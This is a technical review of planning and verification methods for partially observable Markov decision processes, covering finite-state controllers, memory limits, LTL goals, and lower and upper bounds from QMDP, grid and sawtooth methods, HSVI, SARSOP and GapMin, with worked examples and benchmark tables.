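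The best controllers can be large. For Lanes+, the optimal controller stores about 8,100 entries, while one with 34 entries takes 6,591 steps. Someone who has to inspect the controller or run it on a small device may prefer the smaller one. SAYNT uses a third to a quarter of the memory that Storm needs on its own.

In a preliminary comparison on discounted problems, the point-based solver SARSOP beat SAYNT on most benchmarks with common discount factors. When the discount factor was very close to 1 and many beliefs were reachable, SARSOP typically failed to improve on its initial alpha-vectors, and SAYNT did better. A policy made of alpha-vectors is also harder to run than a finite-state controller, because it requires updating the belief throughout, while a controller only requires looking up the next action and node.

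### Learning a controller from samples

Planners that simulate many possible futures can often recommend good actions in models too large for exhaustive methods, but they don't prove that those actions are good. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, the 2026 paper that relates safety to discounted rewards, uses such a planner only to suggest actions. An algorithm queries the planner after various histories and builds a small finite-state controller that chooses the suggested actions. A model checker then computes the controller's exact probability of staying safe.

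In the paper's example, a robot must, with probability above 0.7, stay on a grid and avoid certain cells. It observes only the colour of its cell, and each move fails with probability 0.1. The first controller always moves right. Four successful moves take the robot off the grid, which happens with probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656. The model checker rejects this controller because the requirement allows failure only with probability less than 0.3. The algorithm then queries the planner on this history, and the planner returns the action "up" after three moves to the right. The resulting four-node controller moves right three times and then goes back and forth between two safe cells. All three moves succeed with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so the controller meets the requirement and 0.729 is a lower bound on the optimal safety probability.

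A bad suggestion from the planner can waste time but cannot make the bound false. The procedure always finishes if the planner's own policy needs only finite memory and meets the requirement by at least a small margin. Otherwise, it may stop without an answer or run forever.

### How much a limited memory can achieve

If PAYNT's best three-node controller is disappointing, the search may have missed a better one, or three nodes may be too few. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, prove a limit that can help distinguish these explanations in discounted problems. A controller with B bits of memory has at most 2^B nodes. It may choose actions at random, change its rules over time and use the current observation without storing it.

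Their theorem considers N groups of beliefs that require different actions, where any wrong action loses at least η in expected value. Let E be the event that the belief is in one of these groups at time t. The loss from limited memory is then at least

γ^t · η · Pr(E) · (H − I − 1) / log₂ N,

or zero if this is negative. H is the uncertainty, in bits, about the correct group after the current observation, and I is the most that the memory can reveal about it. I is at most B, so the loss is positive when many groups are equally likely and the memory has too few bits to distinguish them.

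In one example, Kutay and colleagues can calculate the loss exactly. An object moves at random around a ring with K positions, and the controller earns 1 at each step if it names the current position. The first reading gives this position. After that, a reading gives the position with probability q and otherwise only the latest move. If 2^B divides K, the smallest possible loss is

γ(1 − q)/(1 − γ) · (1 − 2^B/K).

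With unlimited memory, the controller always knows the position and earns 1/(1 − γ). For K = 16, q = 0.2 and γ = 0.95, the best achievable values are:

| Bits of memory | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest value | 5.75 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 12.4 | 20 |

The fourth bit of memory adds more value than the first three together. If a search has found a three-bit controller that earns 12.4, searching further with three bits cannot improve on it, but the optimal value of the POMDP is 20. The general theorem is weaker here than the exact formula. With three bits, H = 4 and I = 3, so the theorem's lower bound on the loss is zero, although the true loss is 7.6. Kutay and colleagues get the exact result from a counting argument, noting that eight memory nodes can identify at most eight of 16 equally likely positions.

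### Goals that concern the whole future

Some goals never end, such as returning to a charging station infinitely often while always avoiding traps. Engineers write these goals in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about infinite runs. In an MDP, a program can find the end components in which a policy can satisfy such a goal forever. It then gives a reward of 1 for reaching any of their states and maximises the expected reward.

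In a POMDP, this reward can overstate the chance of success. Suppose two states in such an end component look the same. The first requires action c, but in the second c leads to a dead end. A decision-maker who sees the state can satisfy the goal with probability 1, but one who does not know which state it is in cannot be certain to succeed. The reward still counts both states as full success.

Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026), in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, instead look for "winning supports", which are sets of hidden states from which one common policy is certain to satisfy the goal. Whether a policy is certain to succeed depends only on which states are possible, not on their probabilities, so an algorithm can check this even though the exact probability of success is uncomputable in general.

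At a given belief, the lower bound is the highest probability that the belief gives to any *one* winning support. Suppose there are four possible states with probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. Repeating action a is certain to succeed from the first two, and repeating c is certain to succeed from the last. The bound is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, achieved by repeating a. It is not 0.9, the total for all three winning states, because no single policy is certain to succeed from all of them. As in clipping, the decision-maker follows a policy suited to part of the belief and assumes the worst about the rest, which here means a success probability of 0.

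Zhou and colleagues tested this on a small POMDP in which the system must visit either of two marked states infinitely often and avoid two forbidden ones. A 2020 method with rewards on hidden states reported a success probability of 1, but the true probability was 0 because the method stopped planning at the first marked state and never learned the action needed to continue. The new method keeps planning until it reaches a belief that gives probability 0.8 to a winning state and 0.2 to a forbidden one, which proves a lower bound of 0.8.

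Stopping at the first belief with a positive bound could be a mistake. In another example, the current belief assigns probability 0.1 to a winning state, and one more action raises this to 0.73. The planner therefore treats "stop here and follow the winning policy" as an additional action and compares it with further exploration.

For larger models, the planner estimates success probabilities by simulation, so the reported results are statistical. It handled models with up to 43,200 states, taking about three minutes to compute the rewards and about three more to plan. Some results were clearly too low. On a 50 × 50 grid with traps to avoid, the success probability was 0.530 for visiting a goal infinitely often but only 0.334 for visiting it at least once. Every run that achieves the first task also achieves the second, so the policy for the harder task would have done better on the easier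 one. Zhou and colleagues explain that the easier task produces a larger combined model, which needs more simulations and a deeper search.

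## Upper bounds for POMDPs: extra information and convexity

One way to get an upper bound for a POMDP is to give the decision-maker information that the real one would not have, which makes the problem easier and its optimal value at least as high. Another is to bound the value at a few selected beliefs and use convexity to bound it at the others.

### Seeing the state late

The simplest version lets the decision-maker see the state from the start. If V(s) is the optimal value of state s in the fully observable MDP, then Σ b(s) · V(s) is an upper bound at belief b, because the decision-maker can always ignore the extra information. This bound is often useless. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Mastermind, a code-breaking game that is trivial for a player who can see the secret code.

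The guessing game has the same problem. The player has to name a hidden state and can wait first, but waiting reveals nothing and switches the state with probability 0.2. Seeing the state raises the value from 0.5 to 1.

The QMDP bound delays the information by one step. The decision-maker has to choose the first action from the belief alone and sees the state from the next step on. Let Q(s, a) be the bound for taking action a in state s. It satisfies

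Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

where the subscripts show what the sum and the maximum range over. The bound at belief b is the highest average Σ b(s) · Q(s, a) over all actions a. For the guessing game with γ = 0.95, this is the earlier bound of 0.95. Since the uncertainty disappears after one step anyway, there is little reason to pay for information in this easier problem. Hauskrecht notes that on some models a policy that always takes the action with the highest QMDP value never gathers information.

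In the fast informed bound, which Hauskrecht introduced, the decision-maker sees each state one step late. After taking action a in state s and observing o, the decision-maker learns s but not the new state s′. One next action a′ therefore has to serve all possible new states:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σₒ maxₐ′ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) · O(s′, a, o) · Q(s′, a′).

In the guessing game, after waiting once, a player learns what the state was before the wait. The state is unchanged with probability 0.8, so the bound is 0.8 · 0.95 = 0.76.

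The two formulas differ in where the maximum stands. QMDP picks the best action separately for every new state, while the fast informed bound picks one action per old state and observation. An exact update would have to pick one plan per observation for all old and new states together. The maximum of a sum is never more than the sum of the maxima, so each step of this kind towards separate choices can only raise the result. Hauskrecht uses this to prove that, at every belief,

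optimal value ≤ fast informed bound ≤ QMDP ≤ fully observable value.

The fast informed bound is also fast enough to compute for large models. Solving an ordinary MDP with one state for each combination of a state, an action and an observation gives the bound. As a compromise between this bound and the exact update, Hauskrecht suggests letting the decision-maker learn only which group of states the old state belonged to, but leaves open how to choose the groups.

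Krale and colleagues delay the information by one more step. Their tighter informed bound uses one-step beliefs, which are the beliefs that can arise one step after the decision-maker knew the state. Let bₛₐₒ be the belief after taking action a in a known state s and observing o, and let R(b, a) be the average reward of action a at belief b. Then

Q(b, a) = R(b, a) + γ · Σₒ maxₐ′ Σₛ b(s) · Pr(o | s, a) · Q(bₛₐₒ, a′).

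The decision-maker has to choose the next action a′ without knowing s, but from then on the formula uses beliefs in which s is known. In the guessing game, the player has to wait twice to learn the initial state. By then, the state is the same as at the start with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so the bound is 0.68 · 0.95² ≈ 0.61.

Longer delays would tighten the bound further. In this game, a delay of three steps would give 0.52, and four would give the exact value. But each extra step multiplies the number of beliefs the solver has to store. Hallway2, a standard robot navigation problem, has 92 states, about 3,400 one-step beliefs and about 229,000 two-step beliefs, so Krale and colleagues stop at a delay of two.

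To guarantee an upper bound, the delayed information has to come in addition to the normal observations. A separate literature covers MDPs in which the decision-maker sees each state after a fixed delay and observes nothing in the meantime. The value of such a model is not always an upper bound for the POMDP, because the decision-maker in the POMDP may learn something useful from earlier observations.

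### Choosing how to split a belief

Suppose a belief b is a weighted average of other beliefs b₁, b₂, … with weights w₁, w₂, … that add up to 1. Since the value function V of a POMDP is convex,

V(b) ≤ w₁ · V(b₁) + w₂ · V(b₂) + …

The inequality still holds if upper bounds replace the values on the right. It can also be read as a statement about information. Suppose someone picks one of the beliefs bᵢ at random according to the weights, draws the hidden state from it, and tells the decision-maker which belief was picked. The state still has distribution b overall, but the decision-maker now knows more.

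The tighter informed bound splits every new belief in this way, into one-step beliefs with weights that its formula fixes. Other splits are often possible, and they all give valid upper bounds. The optimised version uses the split that gives the lowest bound, and the starting belief may be one of the pieces. In the guessing game, waiting at the even belief (0.5, 0.5) leads back to the even belief. The tighter informed bound splits it into (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), with weight 1/2 each. In the optimised version, the lowest bound comes from leaving it unsplit, which is allowed because it is also the starting belief. Waiting is then worth 0.95 · 0.5 = 0.475 and guessing at once is worth 0.5, so the bound is 0.5, which is exact.

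The standard Tiger problem is an example where some splitting is unavoidable. Listening gives a reward of −1, opening the tiger-free door gives 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. Opening either door restarts the game with the tiger placed at random. The discount factor is again 0.95.

With the fast informed bound, the player knows where the tiger is after listening once, because the tiger does not move while the player listens. The player can then alternate between listening and opening the correct door, for a value of (−1 + 0.95 · 10)/(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 87.2. With the tighter informed bound, the player has to listen twice before opening each door, and the value falls to 49.6.

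In the real problem, hearing the tiger on the left changes the belief from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.85, 0.15). The tighter informed bound splits this into certainty that the tiger is on the left, with weight 0.85, and certainty that it is on the right, with weight 0.15. The optimised bound uses

(0.85, 0.15) = 0.7 · (1, 0) + 0.3 · (0.5, 0.5).

With weight 0.3, the player now learns nothing from listening, and the bound falls to 40.5. This is still more than twice the optimal value of about 19.4, because with weight 0.7 a single noise makes the player certain.

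| Bound | When the decision-maker sees the state | Guessing game | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully observable MDP | At once | 1 | 200 |
| QMDP | From the next step on | 0.95 | 189 |
| Fast informed | One step late | 0.76 | 87.2 |
| Tighter informed | Two steps late | 0.61 | 49.6 |
| Optimised | Depends on the best split | 0.5 | 40.5 |
| Optimal value | Never | 0.5 | 19.4 |

To find the best split, the solver must solve a linear program for every belief, action, observation and next action, and repeat this every round because the values change. Krale and colleagues consider this too much computation for most purposes. For their entropy-based bound, the solver chooses the weights once and reuses them. Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is. The even belief has an entropy of 1 bit, (0.8, 0.2) has 0.72 bits, and certainty has 0. The solver picks the split whose pieces have the highest average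 entropy, expecting less informative pieces to give a tighter upper bound. In both the guessing game and Tiger, this gives the same result as full optimisation. In general, though, the entropy-based bound may even be looser than the tighter informed bound, since nothing guarantees that the most uncertain pieces have the lowest values.

Krale and colleagues also tried a rule that needs no linear programs. It finds the one-step belief that covers as much of the new belief as possible and splits the remainder into known states. On Hallway2, this reduced computing time from 777 to 208 seconds with almost the same result, but on some other models its bound was looser than the plain tighter informed bound.

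### Why the iteration can stop at any time

A solver computes all these bounds by repeated updates, as in value iteration. Let H be the update for one of the bounds. Two properties are enough to make every intermediate result sound, provided the first estimate U is an upper bound on the optimal value V:

- H is monotone, so U ≥ V implies HU ≥ HV.
- HV ≥ V, because an update that gives the decision-maker extra information cannot return less than the true value.

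Together they give HU ≥ HV ≥ V, and the same argument applies to every later update, so the solver can stop whenever it runs out of time.

The updates can safely start from R/(1 − γ), where R is the largest reward for a single step. In the guessing game this is 20. Krale and colleagues start QMDP from this value, then start each tighter bound from the result of the next looser one. With γ = 0.95, the result after 250 updates is within about 0.00005 times the range of the rewards of its limit. Starting from 0 would lead to the same limit, but the intermediate results could be below the optimal value. In Tiger, the fast informed bound at the even belief would be −1 after one update, while the optimal value is 19.4.

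If the computation of a bound stops early, the bound is still valid but may be looser than necessary. In their preprint, Krale and colleagues started the optimised bound from the fast informed bound. On a navigation model called Hallway1, the optimised bound was still at 1.18 when time ran out, while the entropy-based bound had already reached 1.17. In the published version, the optimised bound starts from the entropy-based bound, so it cannot end up higher.

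Without discounting, iteration may fail to tighten the bounds. With γ = 1, the fast informed bound q for waiting in the guessing game satisfies q = max(0.8, q). Every q ≥ 0.8 is a solution, so an iteration that starts at 1 stays at 1, as in the game with two rooms. Krale and colleagues leave problems without discounting to future work.

### Grids of beliefs

The bounds so far use beliefs that arise from known states. In 1991 William Lovejoy proposed using a regular grid of beliefs instead, with a fixed resolution η as in belief clipping. The grid divides the belief space into small pieces, which are line segments for two hidden states and triangles for three. Any belief lies in one of these pieces, and a short calculation expresses it as a weighted average of that piece's corners. *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Real-Time Systems* (Norman, Parker and Zou, 2015)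 used such grids in PRISM to bound the results of POMDPs that come from models with clocks.

Bork and colleagues describe the method as building a new MDP, the discretised belief MDP, whose states are the grid beliefs. When an action and an observation would lead from a grid belief to a belief b′ between grid points, the system instead jumps at random to one of the grid points around b′, called its neighbourhood, with the weights as probabilities. By convexity, this cannot lower the value. The new MDP is finite and fully observable, so any sound MDP method can solve it, and its optimal value is an upper bound for the POMDP.

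For Tiger with η = 2, the grid consists of the two certain beliefs and the even one. In the POMDP, listening at the even belief leads to (0.85, 0.15) or (0.15, 0.85). In the discretised belief MDP, it leads to certainty with probability 0.7 and back to the even belief with probability 0.3. The optimal value of this three-state MDP is 67.9. The optimised bound uses the same three beliefs and the same weights but is much lower, because under that bound the player has to choose the next action before learning which grid point applies, whereas in the discretised belief MDP the player sees the new grid point first.

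A finer grid makes the jumps smaller:

| Resolution η | Grid beliefs | Upper bound for Tiger |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 67.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 46.7 |
| 8 | 9 | 30.1 |
| Optimal value | | 19.4 |

With two hidden states, doubling the resolution η only about doubles the number of grid beliefs. With ten states that look alike, the number grows from 715 at η = 4 to 293,930 at η = 12, so using a fine grid everywhere would take too much computation for such models.

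### Refining only where it matters

Bork and colleagues build the discretised belief MDP step by step from the starting belief, so grid points that the system never reaches require no computation. They also use cut-offs, with the fully observable value as the upper bound. A model checker solves the resulting MDP, then the program refines it and repeats the process.

The program decides where to refine as follows.

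- It gives each observation a score for how well the grid fits the beliefs with that observation. The score is high if the beliefs lie close to grid points and low if their weights are spread evenly over several. The resolution starts at 3 and doubles for the observations with the lowest scores.
- It explores beyond a belief only if the lower and upper bounds there are still far apart, by more than 10% at first and by less in later rounds.
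- From the second round on, it also ignores beliefs that no nearly optimal policy of the previous round would reach.

Every round produces a valid upper bound, so the user can stop as soon as the bound meets the requirement. However, the bounds fail to converge on some POMDPs.

The experiments covered maximal probabilities and minimal costs without discounting. The table shows upper bounds on maximal probabilities for six models. In Refuel, a robot that cannot observe its own position must reach a target without running out of energy. In Drone, a drone must avoid an obstacle that it sees only at close range. Nrp is a protocol designed to prevent either party from denying that an exchange took place, and the Crypt models describe a cryptographic protocol.

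| Model | Fully observable | Grid, η = 4 | Grid, η = 12 | Refinement, up to 30 minutes | Optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel 06 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Refuel 08 | 0.99 | 0.76 | Out of memory | 0.58 | At least 0.45 |
| Drone 4-1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | Out of memory | 0.97 | At least 0.84 |
| Nrp 8 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Crypt 4 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
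| Crypt 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.2 |

Assuming full observability gives a poor approximation for the two protocols, where the attacker's difficulty comes from what it cannot see. For Nrp 8, the fully observable bound is 1, while refinement finds the exact value of 0.12. Only the refined bound could prove a requirement that the value be at most 0.15.

Crypt 6 is the worst case in the table. None of the grids comes close to the optimal value of 0.2, and refinement does worse than a fixed resolution of 12. But only finitely many beliefs can arise in this model, and Storm solves the exact belief MDP in 8.5 seconds. Bork and colleagues found that this happens quite often on their benchmarks, so it is sensible to try the exact belief MDP first.

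On a network model with about 20,000 states, Storm took 2.2 seconds to prove an upper bound of 560 on the expected reward with η = 4. PRISM took 503 seconds to compute the interval [557, 559], which also includes a lower bound. Bork and colleagues attribute most of the difference to building the MDP step by step and to a more efficient implementation. Storm spends most of its time storing beliefs and computing their neighbourhoods, and comparatively little solving the MDP.

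### The sawtooth bound

Many solvers for discounted POMDPs choose their beliefs during a search instead of fixing a grid, so the beliefs form no regular pattern. A linear program can bound the value at a new belief by finding the best way to write it as a weighted average of the stored ones, but a solver may need such a bound millions of times. The sawtooth bound takes less computation because it combines the beliefs that put all probability on a single state with only one other stored belief at a time.

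Let U(s) be the upper bound when state s is known, and U(b′) the upper bound at a stored belief b′. To bound the value at b, the solver first finds the largest share c of b′ that fits into b, which is the smallest ratio b(s)/b′(s) over all states with b′(s) > 0. It then splits the rest of b into known states. The result is

Σ b(s) · U(s) − c · (Σ b′(s) · U(s) − U(b′)).

The first sum is the bound from the known states alone, and the second term is the improvement due to b′. The solver computes this bound for every stored belief and keeps the lowest result. With two hidden states, each stored belief cuts a notch into the straight line between the two certain beliefs, which makes the graph look like a saw.

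In the earlier example with the states left and right, the optimal value is 1 at both ends and 0.6 in the middle. Suppose the solver has stored the value 0.6 at the beliefs (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) and needs a bound at (0.5, 0.5). A linear program would give each stored belief a weight of one half and return 0.6, the exact value. The sawtooth bound can use only one stored belief. The largest weight it can give that belief is 0.5/0.6 = 0.833, so the bound is 1 − 0.833 · 0.4 = 0.667.

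This looser bound takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of stored beliefs to compute. It depends heavily on the values U(s) at the known states, since they nearly always receive some of the weight. Solvers usually take these values from the fast informed bound.

### What the tighter bounds achieve in practice

Krale and colleagues compared the bounds on 14 models with γ = 0.95 and a time limit of 1,200 seconds. In the table below, the lower bounds come from the solver SARSOP and stand in for the optimal value. In Tag, a robot must catch a moving opponent. In Grid6x6, a robot can see which column it is in but not which row. In RockSample, a rover must find out which rocks are worth collecting.

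| Model | Lower bound | Fast informed | Tighter informed | Entropy-based | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 19.4 | 87.2 | 49.6 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| Grid6x6 | 6.42 | 8.31 | 8.15 | 7.25 | 7.19 |
| Tag | −10.8 | −4.75 | −5.58 | −5.57 | −5.64 |
| Hallway2 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| RockSample (5,3) | 16.9 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 |

The improvement was large on Tiger and modest on most of the bigger models. RockSample (5,3) hardly benefits because all its uncertainty is about the initial state, so once the decision-maker knows the state, it stays known. It has 201 states, so there are only 202 beliefs to store, including the starting belief.

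On Hallway2, the fast informed bound took 4 seconds, the tighter informed bound 50 and the entropy-based bound 780, while the optimised bound did not finish within the time limit. On Tag, the optimised bound took 519 seconds, compared with 17 for the tighter informed bound. The entropy-based and optimised bounds are therefore mostly not worth the extra computing time on the larger models.

Krale and colleagues mainly tested whether better starting values help SARSOP, which uses the sawtooth upper bound and focuses its search on beliefs that an optimal policy is likely to reach. They replaced only the starting values at beliefs where the state is known. The numbers below are relative gaps, (U − L)/|L|, at the starting belief. The time spent computing the starting values counts toward each run.

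| Model | Fast informed, 10 min | Tighter informed, 10 min | Fast informed, 1 hour | Tighter informed, 1 hour | Entropy-based, 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-out-of-N (3) | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Grid6x6 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Tag | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Hallway2 | 1.77 | 1.53 | 1.56 | 1.35 | 1.37 |
| RockSample (7,8) | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
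| Fourth | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 1.38 |

K-out-of-N is a maintenance problem in which inspecting a component costs money. On the smaller, two-component version, SARSOP converged in 101 seconds with the tighter informed bound and 612 seconds with the fast informed bound.

After ten minutes, the older fast informed bound did better on RockSample (7,8) and on Fourth, a navigation model with about 1,100 states and nearly as many observations. On these models, the fast informed bound took about 100 seconds to compute. The tighter informed bound took more than 400, which left SARSOP less than a third of the ten minutes for its search. After an hour, the tighter bound was ahead on Fourth and still slightly behind on RockSample. The entropy-based bound was clearly the best choice only on Grid6x6. On a communication model called Aloha, it raised the total time from 45 to 945 seconds.

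The time saved grew with the discount factor on Tiger and K-out-of-N, but the starting values made little difference on RockSample (5,3). Krale and colleagues tested this only on small models.

The preprint gives the intervals behind these gaps. They show that the new starting values changed the upper bounds but had almost no effect on the lower bounds, and that the search does little to lower the upper bound. On Hallway2, SARSOP lowered the upper bound to 0.90 in an hour when it started from the fast informed bound, while the tighter informed bound gives 0.89 in 50 seconds without any search. The same was true of Hallway1 and K-out-of-N (3). Even with the better start, SARSOP's interval for Hallway2 after an hour was [0.36, 0.85], so the best policy it found could be nearly optimal or earn less than half of what is possible.

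## Searching where the two bounds disagree

A fine grid uses computing time on many beliefs that hardly affect the value at the starting belief. Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), which Smith and Simmons first published in 2004, uses the bounds to choose which beliefs to update. It follows one path at a time from the starting belief towards beliefs where the lower and upper bounds are far apart, and updates both bounds on the way back.

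### One trial, step by step

The user chooses a target ε for the gap at the starting belief. Each path is called a trial. At step t of a trial, HSVI does the following:

1. It stops going forward if the gap at the current belief is at most ε/γ^t.
2. Otherwise, it computes an upper bound for each action from the upper bounds at the possible next beliefs, and takes the action with the highest one.
3. For each observation that could follow, it works out by how much the gap at the next belief exceeds ε/γ^(t+1), and multiplies this excess by the probability of the observation. It follows the observation with the largest product.

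When the path ends, HSVI goes back along it. At each belief, a point-based backup adds an alpha-vector to the lower bound, and a Bellman update adds a point to the upper bound. HSVI runs trials until the gap at the starting belief is at most ε.

As an example, take the version of the Tiger problem in which opening the tiger-free door wins with probability 0.8, with γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.01. At the even belief, the blind policies give a lower bound of 0.4 and full observation gives an upper bound of 0.8. Listening has an upper bound of 0.95 · 0.8 = 0.76 and opening a door only 0.4, so HSVI listens. A noise on the left leads to the belief (0.85, 0.15), where the bounds are [0.68, 0.8] and listening still has the highest upper bound. The next noise could be on either side:

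| Next noise | Probability | Next belief | Gap | Excess over 0.011 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left again | 0.745 | (0.97, 0.03) | 0.024 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Right | 0.255 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.4 | 0.389 | 0.099 |

HSVI follows the less likely noise, which leads back to the even belief. The path then alternates between the same two kinds of belief until step 49, when the permitted gap reaches 0.123 and exceeds the actual gap of 0.12. On the way back, the first update narrows the interval at the even belief from [0.4, 0.8] to [0.646, 0.76], and the next narrows the interval at (0.85, 0.15) from [0.68, 0.8] to [0.706, 0.749].

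### Why the highest upper bound

A search may need to explore an action because its upper bound is high, even if that bound is loose. Suppose the bounds are [4, 9] for turning left and [5, 6] for turning right, so the optimal value lies in [5, 9]. A search that always explored the action with the higher lower bound would keep turning right. Even if it found that turning right is worth exactly 5.5, the interval for the optimal value would still be [5.5, 9], and only exploring the left turn could narrow it further.

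Exploring left helps in either case. If turning left is worth 8, its lower bound rises towards 8. If it is worth only 4.5, its upper bound eventually falls below 6, and the search switches to exploring right. This argument assumes that enough exploration brings a loose upper bound down, which is true with discounting.

### Why every trial ends

The permitted gap ε/γ^t grows without limit as t increases, while no gap ever exceeds the largest initial gap W. Every trial therefore stops after at most

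⌈log(W/ε) / log(1/γ)⌉

steps, which is 72 in the Tiger example. Allowing wider gaps at later steps does no harm, because an update multiplies them by γ at each step on the way back. A gap of ε/γ^t at step t adds at most ε to the gap at the start.

Smith and Simmons prove that each trial brings at least one more point of the search tree within its permitted gap, and that point stays there because updates never widen an interval. The tree has finitely many points within 72 steps, so HSVI eventually reaches its target. Their limit on the number of updates is about 9 · 10⁵⁷ for the Tiger example, but they note that the algorithm is much faster in practice.

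Computing the upper bound can be worthwhile even for someone who only wants a good policy. Smith and Simmons compared HSVI with point-based value iteration (PBVI), which keeps only a lower bound and so can do each update much faster. On the small Hallway model, both took roughly the same time to find equally good policies. On Tag, which has 870 states, HSVI took 39 seconds and PBVI took 180,880 seconds. The two programs ran on different but apparently comparable computers. On the larger models, a gap remained between HSVI's bounds at the end of the run, so it had found good policies without proving that they were nearly optimal.

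HSVI2, an improved version from 2005, starts from tighter bounds and replaces the linear programs for the upper bound with the sawtooth bound. Smith and Simmons (2012), in *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms*, report that it was more than a hundred times faster on some models. They also prove that a solver can choose beliefs more sparsely when they take more steps to reach, because discounting makes errors there matter less. Their proof considers only the number of steps, not how likely the system is to reach a belief. Including these probabilities improved the search in practice, but the proof fails when they are included.

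### SARSOP and GapMin

Many beliefs are reachable only through suboptimal actions. Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee (2008) developed SARSOP for robot planning. It concentrates on beliefs that an optimal policy can reach. Such a policy isn't known in advance, so SARSOP revises its estimate of which beliefs these are as its bounds improve.

Both HSVI and SARSOP follow one path to its end before starting another, which can lead to many updates at distant beliefs with little influence on the start. Choosing one observation at a time can also miss the belief that contributes most to the gap overall, as *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) points out. GapMin, by Poupart, Kim and Kim (2011), in *Closing the Gap*, therefore keeps all the beliefs it has reached in a queue. It gives each belief the score

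(probability of reaching it) · γ^depth · (gap at the belief)

and always expands the one with the highest score.

GapMin also computes a tighter upper bound by using linear programs instead of the sawtooth bound. The linear programs take longer, but Poupart and colleagues noticed that the best weights for combining the stored beliefs rarely change when the values do. GapMin therefore solves each linear program once, reuses its weights for many updates, and solves it again only after the next search for new beliefs. With fixed weights, the stored beliefs act as the states of a larger POMDP, and computing the fast informed bound of that POMDP spreads every improvement to the other stored beliefs.

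The tests used 64 problems from a public collection maintained by Anthony Cassandra. Within 1,000 seconds, GapMin solved 46 of them to nearly three significant digits, compared with 32 for HSVI2 and 31 for SARSOP. None of the programs solved 18 of the problems. On these, a version of GapMin had the smallest gap 12 times, SARSOP 4 times and HSVI2 twice. The results on four models show where GapMin helped and where it did not:

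| Model | States | HSVI2 | SARSOP | GapMin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng D4-1 | 4 | [6715, 6882] | [6715, 6894] | [6711, 6721] |
| Tiger-grid | 36 | [2.138, 2.525] | [2.267, 2.529] | [2.271, 2.402] |
| Hallway2 | 92 | [0.361, 0.886] | [0.374, 0.898] | [0.362, 0.790] |
| Pentagon | 212 | [0.634, 0.826] | [0.696, 0.827] | [0, 0.826] |

On the first model, HSVI2 and SARSOP had better lower bounds than GapMin, whose only advantage was in the upper bound. GapMin stored only 45 beliefs for that bound, while SARSOP stored 6,222. On Pentagon, the upper bound was already good and most of the remaining improvement had to come from the lower bound, where GapMin has no advantage. GapMin's lower bound was still 0 after 1,000 seconds and reached 0.675 after 50,000 seconds, compared with 0.757 for SARSOP. On Hallway2, the longer run narrowed GapMin's interval to [0.468, 0.694], while SARSOP's was [0.434,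 0.882].

Some of the 64 problems had no discounting, and Poupart and colleagues gave them a discount factor of 0.999. A reward received after 1,000 steps then counts for 37% of its original value, so the resulting intervals may not contain the optimal value of the original problem.

### Loops without discounting

New variants of HSVI often keep the discount factor below 1, as *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) does. In the Tiger example with γ = 1, the permitted gap stays at 0.01 at every step. Listening still has the highest upper bound at every belief on the path, and HSVI still follows the noise that leads back to the even belief. The trial therefore never ends, and HSVI never improves its bounds because it updates them only on the way back.

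Limiting the length of a trial would fix this, but upper bounds can still stop improving. In the undiscounted guessing game, waiting leads back to the same belief, so an upper bound of 1 stays at 1. Waiting then always has the highest upper bound, so the search keeps choosing it. The program cannot merge all the loops in advance, as it could in the game with two rooms, because a POMDP may have infinitely many beliefs.

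Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, nevertheless ran SARSOP with γ = 1 to compute the probability of satisfying a logical formula. This often worked. On a rock-sampling model with 12,545 states, the gap fell below 0.001 in under two minutes. On a drone model with 2,402 states, SARSOP ran out of memory after about three and a half hours, with a gap of 0.019. Bouton and colleagues write that any precision is reachable with unlimited computing time, but this cannot be true for all POMDPs, since no algorithm can approximate the reachability value of every POMDP.

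### Discount factors close to 1

Bounds computed with a discount factor just below 1 can be far from the true value of a reachability problem. Ho and colleagues ran SARSOP for up to 15 minutes on reachability problems with different discount factors. In Grid-av 20, a robot has to cross a 20 × 20 grid without hitting an obstacle, and each move fails with probability 0.5. The true reachability value is about 0.78, but at γ = 0.95 SARSOP returned [0.028, 0.049]. This interval is correct for the discounted problem, in which a success after 60 steps counts as only 0.046. Although the interval is narrow, the reachability value is about 16 times its upper bound.

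Higher discount factors gave these results on Grid-av 20 and on the Refuel 06 model:

| Discount factor | Grid-av 20 | Refuel 06 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | [0.155, 0.212] | [0.32, 0.33] |
| 0.99 | [0.332, 0.38] | [0.39, 0.39] |
| 0.999 | [0.709, 0.721] | [0.63, 0.63] |
| 0.99999 | [0.781, 0.782] | [0.20, 0.98] |
| 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ | [0, 1] | [0.18, 0.98] |
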